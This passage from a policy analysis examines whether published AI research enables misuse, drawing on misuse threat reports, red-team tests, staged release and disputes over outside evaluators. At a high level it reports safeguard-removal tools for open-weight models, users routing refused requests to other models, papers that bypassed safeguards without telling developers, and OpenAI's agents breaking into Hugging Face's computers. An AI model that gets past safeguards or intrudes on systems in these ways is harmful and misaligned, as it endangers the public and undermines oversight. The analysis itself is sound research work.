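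Independent experts who test models sometimes reach more alarming conclusions. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that several of them told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed and dangerous answers, in one case including suggestions the expert had not requested. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Neither argument settles whether the chatbots provided uplift. The experts had no comparison group to show that a person could have done less without a chatbot, and a novice might not have found the public information unaided. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, makes the latter point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he contrasts typing one question with "trying and probably failing to search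 for the pieces yourself".

Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' study could search the internet, yet those with AI were still far more accurate on most tasks, which supports Götting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could be an attention hazard, because malicious people could learn from it that AI can make up for missing expertise. They published it anyway, without operational details, because they thought governments and developers needed the warning.

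### Few experiments use research on AI itself

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology or software flaws. Papers in those fields can describe something dangerous directly, while most AI papers describe how to build, modify or study a model. Trials in which people use a chatbot show that AI research had consequences, since it produced the chatbot, but they don't show what would have happened if the researchers who built it had published less.

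The reproduction tests described earlier come closest to measuring this effect. Agents did much better with papers that released more material, but the tests compared different papers, all of them harmless. A better experiment would use the same AI papers for everyone, giving some agents or programmers everything, others the text without the code, and others only the news that the method works. For papers about weaknesses in safeguards, researchers could test the methods on their own models in a closed laboratory and publish only the success rates.

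Such an experiment would cost less than eight weeks in a biology laboratory because participants would need only computers. It would show how much each level of detail helps someone who wants to use the method, but not how many people want to use it for harm or how many of them would have found it without the publication.

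## What recorded misuse shows about the role of published research

Records of real misuse can show whether anyone has used published research to do harm, which experiments can't. To attribute harm to a publication, an investigator would need evidence that the wrongdoer used it, that nothing else would have served as well, and that there would have been less harm without it. Most records contain little about what the wrongdoer had read and almost nothing about what would have happened without the publication.

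Misusing an AI product is also different from misusing research. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a scam email or a recipe benefits from Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, but they are using a product. The link to research is much closer when someone uses a particular paper, program or set of model weights to do harm.

### Sexual images made without consent

The link is easiest to see in fake sexual images of real people. In late 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" used free machine-learning software to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Image generators later made such fakes much easier to produce. Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg published the design behind one of them, Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, and its weights became public in August 2022. Hobbyists adapted the model to particular styles and people, often with LoRA, a method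 that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021 for language models. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights without changing the original ones, so the result is a small file that is easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The models' descriptions and other metadata suggest that many were meant for making sexual images.

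These numbers don't measure how many victims there are. Several models may depict the same woman, and a single model can produce any number of images of her. Some people who downloaded a model may never have made a sexual image with it. But the researchers think they found only a fraction of these models, because many people keep their models to themselves or share them privately.

Each of these models builds on a base model whose weights had been published. Published weights were necessary for this way of making images, because hardly any hobbyist could afford to train an image generator from scratch. The papers alone would have helped much less. In August 2022, Google researchers described DreamBooth, another way to teach an image generator a particular subject, without releasing their code. Independent programmers had a version working with Stable Diffusion within weeks, but only because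 they already had its weights.

There would probably have been less harm if nobody had released such weights. People could fake sexual photographs with editing software long before these models existed, but a convincing fake took skill and time. It is much less clear that withholding any one model would have helped once others were available. *Deepfakes on Demand* names Flux, a later open model, as one that people can easily adapt for this purpose. The study also found that hosting sites had rules against such content but enforced them poorly. Better enforcement could therefore have prevented some of the harm without any change in what researchers published.

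### What malicious users ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on people who misuse AI models. Many of the requests in these reports resemble ordinary office work. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to do its existing work faster and with fewer mistakes. Anthropic (2025) found a chatbot for romance scams and a service that created false identities.

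Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 characters on fake dating apps. In two weeks, the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were chatting with humans. The studio needed access to a good language model, but it didn't need to know how one works.

Propagandists use the models in similar ways. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators whom OpenAI banned that October had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Their most successful trick was to impersonate a Peruvian education authority and persuade schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* describes another Russian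 operation, which used research only to fill the think tank's website with stolen academic papers.

### Published knowledge in computer attacks

People who attack computers rely more on published knowledge, but most of it comes from computer security. Google saw attackers experiment with a public archive of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which someone had packaged for an AI coding tool to learn from. A North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse publicly listed flaws and test programs that exploit them. Criminals Anthropic banned appeared to collect reports that security researchers submit to companies for a reward, and to search them for information about their targets.

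A software update can reveal as much to attackers as a published paper. *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a Hindustan Times article on Google's November 2026 report, explains that AI agents can compare a program before and after an update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

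The closest thing to published AI research in these cases is free software that coordinates several AI agents during an attack. Its stated purpose is usually to help companies test their own defences. Anthropic found that several operations it stopped used such software or modified versions of it. One French-speaking activist, working alone, used such software to target 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into at least 14.

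Attackers did use published AI tools, but it is doubtful that they needed them. Anthropic notes that other groups built their own systems to do the same job. The activist had Claude write several other tools, including a search engine for stolen personal data, and might have been able to get it to write a substitute for the public software too. Using the existing software probably saved him time. It is hard to say how many of the 14 break-ins depended on it, because he also found a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and paid for none of his computing, running the campaign for a month on access keys he had stolen from Anthropic's customers.

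Recorded misuse of AI often involves stolen access keys. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's view that the cost of good models and computing is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. If so, many of these attackers need access to models more than they need explanations of how models work.

AI research can also reach the wrong people without being published. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports that a group linked to China broke into North American research institutions to steal their AI research. The group also set up open-weight models, whose weights are published, on the institutions' computers, which let it avoid the restrictions that companies place on access to their models.

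### Scientists who used AI with technical literature

Anthropic's 2026 report contains the best evidence on whether people with dangerous projects use AI to digest scientific papers. It describes five cases in biology, and Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature to design studies, interpret data and decide which experiments mattered most.

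Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. The researcher was using two of Anthropic's weakest models because its filters had blocked this work on the stronger ones. In another case, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to write a complete grant application for poxvirus research, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. This saves a lot of work, although writing an application is much less than doing the research.

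These cases provide little evidence about whether AI helps people understand technical papers they couldn't otherwise follow, because the users were working scientists, often with laboratories, who could presumably have read the papers themselves. Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm, and the same research might lead to vaccines. It became suspicious partly because they hid their locations and, in one case, asked Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

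The literature in these cases was also about biology, so withholding AI papers would not have kept it from the researchers. In Yemen, a group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance programs for rockets, starting partly from a free autopilot program that anyone can download. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Here too, the public material came from outside AI research, and Claude mainly helped adapt it.

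### How the companies knew

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection programs, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public information. In the bird flu case, Anthropic could read the conversations. It found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group of investigators. OpenAI learnt about much of the Russian campaign in Latin America from reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT.

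Google sometimes has to infer whether an attacker used AI at all. In May 2026, it described a program that criminals had written to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the program, although it didn't think the model was its own. The code had an unusual number of explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score.

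These methods detect chatbot use reasonably well but are bad at showing whether someone has read a paper. A person who studies a published method and then writes code with Claude may never mention the paper, and the finished code need not contain any sign of it. The threat reports rarely mention AI papers, but they might look much the same even if many attackers had read them, so this is only weak evidence that papers play a small part in misuse.

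### Terrorist use of AI models

Published research on how models work internally has contributed to tools that remove safeguards from open-weight models. These tools matter for terrorism because a model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles between a would-be attacker and detailed advice.

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, reported a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The organisation asked the models for various kinds of help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models refused completely 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

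Open-weight models with their safeguards intact were not always worse than closed ones. The two models that ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But two open-weight models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified, and each model got one chance to answer. Tech Against Terrorism considers its figures a lower limit because a real user could keep asking. That is probably right about the models' willingness to help, but the pilot graded written answers, and the laboratory trials showed that good written answers don't always lead to practical success.

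The organisation also keeps a list of real incidents. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Some or all of those deaths might have happened without AI. The totals don't show how many of the attackers used a model without safeguards, so they can't link research on model internals to any particular attack, even though that research helped make such models possible.

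Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without changing much about what they do, because terrorists have usually preferred cheap and simple technology. Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of this but draws a different conclusion, because an open-weight model without safeguards is also cheap and simple to use. The pilot supports its view that such models will answer, but 30 cases are too few to show whether many terrorists will want to use them.

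### Why the record is incomplete

Each company sees mainly its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious users often combine several models with websites and social media accounts, so one company may see only part of an operation. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, when Claude refused requests from a service for researchers, the service sent them to another company's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, and banning him did not stop it.

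Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately usually leaves no record with any company. The threat reports are therefore least informative about open-weight releases, which are probably the type of publication that helps malicious users most. Researchers could count deepfake models only because their makers had uploaded them to public websites.

The cases that companies find are also a biased sample, partly because careless people are easier to catch. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new rather than typical. Its broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 still includes only people it detected.

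Even the criminals' own accounts may be false. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm everything they claimed. An investigator who took their reports at face value would have overestimated both the campaign and AI's contribution to it.

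Growing numbers of incidents are hard to interpret for another reason:

recorded cases = users × share who misuse the model × share of misuse that someone detects and reports

In an invented example, a company's model has 1 million users, 100 of whom misuse it. The company detects 10% of them and records 10 cases. A year later, the model has 2 million users, 200 of whom misuse it, and the company detects 15% of them and records 30 cases. Recorded misuse has tripled because the model has more users and detection has improved, but the share of users who misuse the model has not changed. The increase would not be evidence that a paper published in the meantime had made misuse easier.

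Counts of misuse also depend on definitions. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security. That month, Anthropic described attacks that ran for hours or days with minimal human supervision, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. The companies may have been describing similar behaviour in different words. Both also have commercial interests in the subject, since Google recommends its own models for defending against the attacks it reports, and Anthropic's report makes accusations against its competitors.

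### How a study could isolate the effect of publication

A better study would compare similar discoveries that differ only in how much researchers publish about them. Security flaws would be a good place to start. A group of software makers and researchers could collect pairs of flaws that were about equally severe, widespread and easy to fix. The maker would release an update and a short notice for every flaw. A coin toss would then decide which flaw in each pair got a detailed paper at once and which got one six months later. The study should include only flaws for which either date would be acceptable, so that it doesn't expose anyone to a danger that researchers would normally avoid.

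The researchers would count attacks before and after the first paper appeared. With invented numbers, the averages might look like this:

| Flaws | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed paper at once | 10 | 34 | +24 |
| Short notice only | 9 | 15 | +6 |

The estimated effect of the paper is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (34 − 10) − (15 − 9) = 18 attacks per week

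Attacks rose by six even where there was no paper, perhaps because attackers had studied the update, as Google says AI agents now do. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the paper's effect by including all 24 additional attacks.

Some flaws attract far more attacks than others, so the study would need many pairs. If the estimated effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 40 attacks per week, the researchers would need about 39 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 18. Random assignment is also important because researchers who decide for themselves may publish the most interesting flaws in the most detail, and attackers may be more interested in those flaws anyway.

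Publication can also teach defenders what to look for, so an increase in reported attacks might reflect better detection. The researchers could avoid this problem by setting up decoy computers that record every attack, or by saving old records and searching all of them later with the same detection program. A paper about one flaw might also lead attackers to similar flaws, including the one in the comparison group, which would make the study underestimate the paper's effect.

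Researchers could test whether attackers had used the paper itself by including a harmless quirk in its example code, such as an unusual order of steps. If the quirk turned up in an attack, the attacker or their AI model had probably copied the code. This would be good evidence that the attacker used the paper, but not that they needed it. The absence of the quirk would prove little, since an attacker could read the paper and write new code.

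The same design could test the effects of publications about AI. Developers of closed models could vary when the detailed paper on each weakness is published, then search their stored conversations for attempts to use that weakness. For image generators, researchers could compare uploads of deepfake models before and after the release of a new open-weight model, using uploads of harmless models, such as those for drawing landscapes, as a control. They would have to count deepfakes made with every base model, because people might switch from an old one to the new one.

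The design works only for misuse that happens often enough to measure. If a publication doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, decades of records would probably contain no attack either way.

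## Ways to limit dangerous detail while keeping research public

Researchers must decide what to publish without knowing how much misuse a paper will cause. They have options besides full publication and silence, most of which make one step harder for an attacker. Developers can also change the model without restricting what is published, for instance by filtering hazardous text out of its training data.

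### Telling the developer first

A researcher who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can report it privately and publish after the developer has had time to fix it. Attackers can still read the paper, but the method no longer works. Computer security researchers have done this for decades, and Google's Project Zero team usually gives a software maker 90 days. In the meantime, users don't know about the weakness. The practice suits closed models best, since nobody can force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model.

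According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many AI researchers never report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer when the flaw affects several. Independent testers lack legal protection, and no system exists for passing a report to every company concerned. An earlier open letter, presented in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called for AI companies to offer legal and technical protection to good-faith testers of their models. No study seems to have measured whether notifying developers early reduces misuse of AI models, so the case for doing so rests mainly on experience with ordinary software.

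### Leaving out details or sharing them with a few people

Leaving out code, settings or data makes a method harder to reproduce. In the reproduction tests described earlier, agents succeeded less often without the original code. But Cottier's estimate that GPT-3's published settings saved only about 8% of the computing suggests that missing details barely slow a rich developer. Without these details, other scientists also lose the chance to check the work.

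Sharing the details only with vetted researchers keeps some of that checking, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. This proved difficult in biology. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. Officials hoped to give the full versions to scientists who needed them, but a World Health Organization meeting two months later found no practical way to do this quickly. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by June. A vetting system therefore has to be in place before a dangerous result is found. Vetting also favours well-connected scientists over students and researchers in poorer countries.

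### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried withholding, vetted sharing and staged release together in 2019. It published a paper on GPT-2 in February but released the weights of the model's four versions one at a time, from smallest to largest.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the training code and the dataset |
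| May | 355 million | Offered the larger versions to selected researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Staged release delays attackers' access to a finished tool. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it had time to see whether people misused the smaller versions and to study the risks of the larger ones. As a result, most outside researchers couldn't examine the full model for almost nine months.

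Through monitoring, OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the largest version's news stories at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the third largest. The difference between the top two was small, so withholding the largest version offered little additional protection. Partners at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

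This record doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm. A spammer who kept quiet would not have turned up on the forums, and people may have left GPT-2 alone because it wasn't very useful to them.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The two students at Brown University published theirs on 22 August, after using about $50,000 of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce released a model of similar size in September. By withholding its model, OpenAI therefore kept a freely downloadable model of this size off the internet for about six months rather than nine.

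### Structured access

OpenAI chose structured access for GPT-3 the following year, letting people use the model through a controlled service while the company kept the weights. Staged release ends with the weights public, but a company can continue structured access indefinitely and withdraw it from users who cause trouble. Withholding the weights also stops attackers from modifying the model or running it in private. The threat reports show that companies ban some malicious users, but others steal access keys or switch to open-weight models.

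Structured access also makes independent study harder. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, cites research showing that outside evaluators typically get only API access, so they can see that a model gave a dangerous answer but can't examine its internals to find the cause.

### Ethics review at conferences

A conference can require researchers to explain how they dealt with the danger of their work, and reject the paper if they haven't. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six leading security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require a separate ethics section in every paper. USENIX also asks researchers to describe what they did to reduce the risks, or to list the risks that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give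 only a sentence or two of guidance.

Machine-learning conferences started earlier. NeurIPS required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with checklist questions a year later.

Happe and Cito then examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. Security firms do this with the owner's permission, but a criminal could point the same agent at someone who hasn't agreed. The researchers scored each paper on eleven points, including these four:

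| Point | What counted | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing dual use | Mentioning possible misuse (12 papers), or giving a concrete example or consequence (19) | 31 |
| Releasing the tool | Publishing the code (21), or only the prompts that direct the attack (6) | 27 |
| Specific countermeasures | Reporting a new flaw or a safeguard bypass to the company responsible, withholding or restricting code for a stated security reason, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers | 8 |
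| Protecting the experiment | Isolating the test computers, requiring human approval of commands, or similar steps | 49 |

Most researchers took care that the agent didn't damage anything during the experiment, but few described steps to stop someone from misusing it later. Only 8 of the 54 papers described specific countermeasures. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the total to about a third. Twenty-three papers didn't say whether their code was available. This wasn't counted as a countermeasure, though some of those researchers may have withheld the code for safety.

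About 52% of the papers that recognized dual use gave defenders at least general advice, compared with 9% of the others. For specific countermeasures alone, the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Papers that released code or prompts recognized dual use more often than the rest (70% against 44%), so their openness was not simply due to carelessness.

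Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the two earliest papers in their collection, one of which they wrote.

The review can't show how much harm these papers caused. Happe and Cito recorded only what the papers reported, so a team that privately warned a developer without mentioning it would count as having done nothing. They didn't check whether anyone had used the released tools in an attack, or whether the eight countermeasures worked. Most of the agents applied well-known techniques, so they may have added little risk, though an agent can still help someone carry out a familiar attack that they couldn't do by hand. The scoring also involved some judgement. Happe scored the papers, two AI models repeated the scoring as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

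Most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules. Only 20 had a separate ethics section, so the rules should at least change the format of papers. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much else, because a team can satisfy most of them by describing the danger. They want conferences to ask directly about the release of code and advice for defenders.

Even strict rules take effect late, because reviewers see a paper after the research is finished, and often after the researchers have posted it online. Nineteen of the 54 papers came from a search for preprints missing from the database of published work. Conference rules also don't bind researchers who never submit to a conference.

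### What arXiv and export law allow

Researchers who bypass conferences face few other checks. arXiv's moderators look at whether a submission is scholarly and fits the server's subjects, but they don't peer-review it or assess how someone might misuse it. The new limit on submissions restricts only their number. Posting a preprint is also close to irreversible, because earlier versions normally remain public even if researchers withdraw the paper.

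American export law also doesn't restrict most publications. The Export Administration Regulations control the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals inside the United States. They do not apply to unclassified technology that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting a paper on an open website normally meets this condition. A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to share broadly and haven't agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software, and neither exemption makes it legal to help someone build a weapon.

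American export controls can make it easier to publish a sensitive method than to share it privately. If an American researcher develops a method on the government's control list, sending it privately to a trusted colleague abroad may require a licence. Posting it publicly generally doesn't, even though the people the researcher is worried about could then read it. This affects few AI papers, because most don't describe anything on the list. But the regulations allow some disclosure of software flaws, so a researcher can usually warn a foreign company about a weakness in its product.

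The government has treated model weights similarly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Other countries can be stricter. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird flu studies, to get an export licence before publishing his paper in an American journal.

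### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Frontier developers decide what to reveal about their models, so outsiders depend on them for evidence of danger. One compromise is for developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days.

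Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, however, cites two unnamed people who said that in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

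The companies fear that evaluators will reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious people. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

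The evaluators had set out their position in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want independent evaluators with full control over their reports, several evaluation groups in each company, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's senior risk staff. They accept that companies may remove material to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety, but only for a limited time. Both sides accept redactions and disagree mainly about how extensive they should be.

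In November, METR reported on its roughly 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could say where the cuts affected its findings, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

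Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would help other developers go faster and increase the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. The letter's conditions might not have prevented these redactions, since it lists both trade secrets and public safety as acceptable reasons, but its time limit would at least let others examine the evidence later.

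OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Another evaluator, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which of its employees the evaluators speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

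Evaluators' hope of being invited back may affect what they publish more than formal control over the text does. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers in July. They said that, apart from the confidential material, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed from their report. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted it.

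In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence can't remove this pressure. He also objects to the evaluators' financial ties to the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, although Transluce accepts no money that gives a funder control over its work. Such ties make it harder for the public to trust a conclusion when the evidence behind it is secret, though they don't show that any report was biased.

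Employees who talk to evaluators may also have reason to worry. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

### When one researcher publishes what others withhold

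All of these restraints weaken when several groups have the same result. Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private, but the Brown students released theirs two months later, so his decision made little difference to what attackers could download.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that *n* groups discover a method that nobody should publish, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently:

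chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 groups it is about 96%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, even if all the groups are careful and mean well. Real groups read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance is probably lower. But reproduction agents may increase the number of groups that can obtain a result, which would make the problem worse.

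Deciding together can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken release. If the ten groups voted and published only with a majority, the chance of one would fall to about 1 in 7,000 under the same assumptions. Giving every group a veto would prevent even more mistaken releases, but it would also block more results that are safe and useful. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a result, there would be a 65% chance that at least one group blocked it.

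The groups would have to know about one another to vote, and asking around can reveal that the method exists. A trusted intermediary could receive confidential descriptions and put groups with the same result in touch. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does something similar for software flaws that affect several companies. Researchers would also need a reason to wait, since the first to publish usually gets the credit. The intermediary could record the date of each submission and later confirm who had the result first.

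Voluntary coordination has worked for short periods. In 2019 Hugging Face and the team behind Grover adopted staged releases like OpenAI's, and Leahy withheld his model, though no rule required it. The arrangement failed when two students who disagreed with it released their own replication of GPT-2. A stronger arrangement would need the support of conferences, funders and the sites that host code and weights. It would also have to cover more than one country, because an agreement among American laboratories doesn't bind a developer in China. Rival companies would have to make sure that agreeing to withhold research didn't break competition law.

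Anthropic's redactions, too, are useful only if other developers haven't already found the methods that speed up its research. If they have, hiding the methods slows nobody down and still keeps the public from checking METR's conclusions. Someone with access to several companies could find out whether they have, but according to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time.
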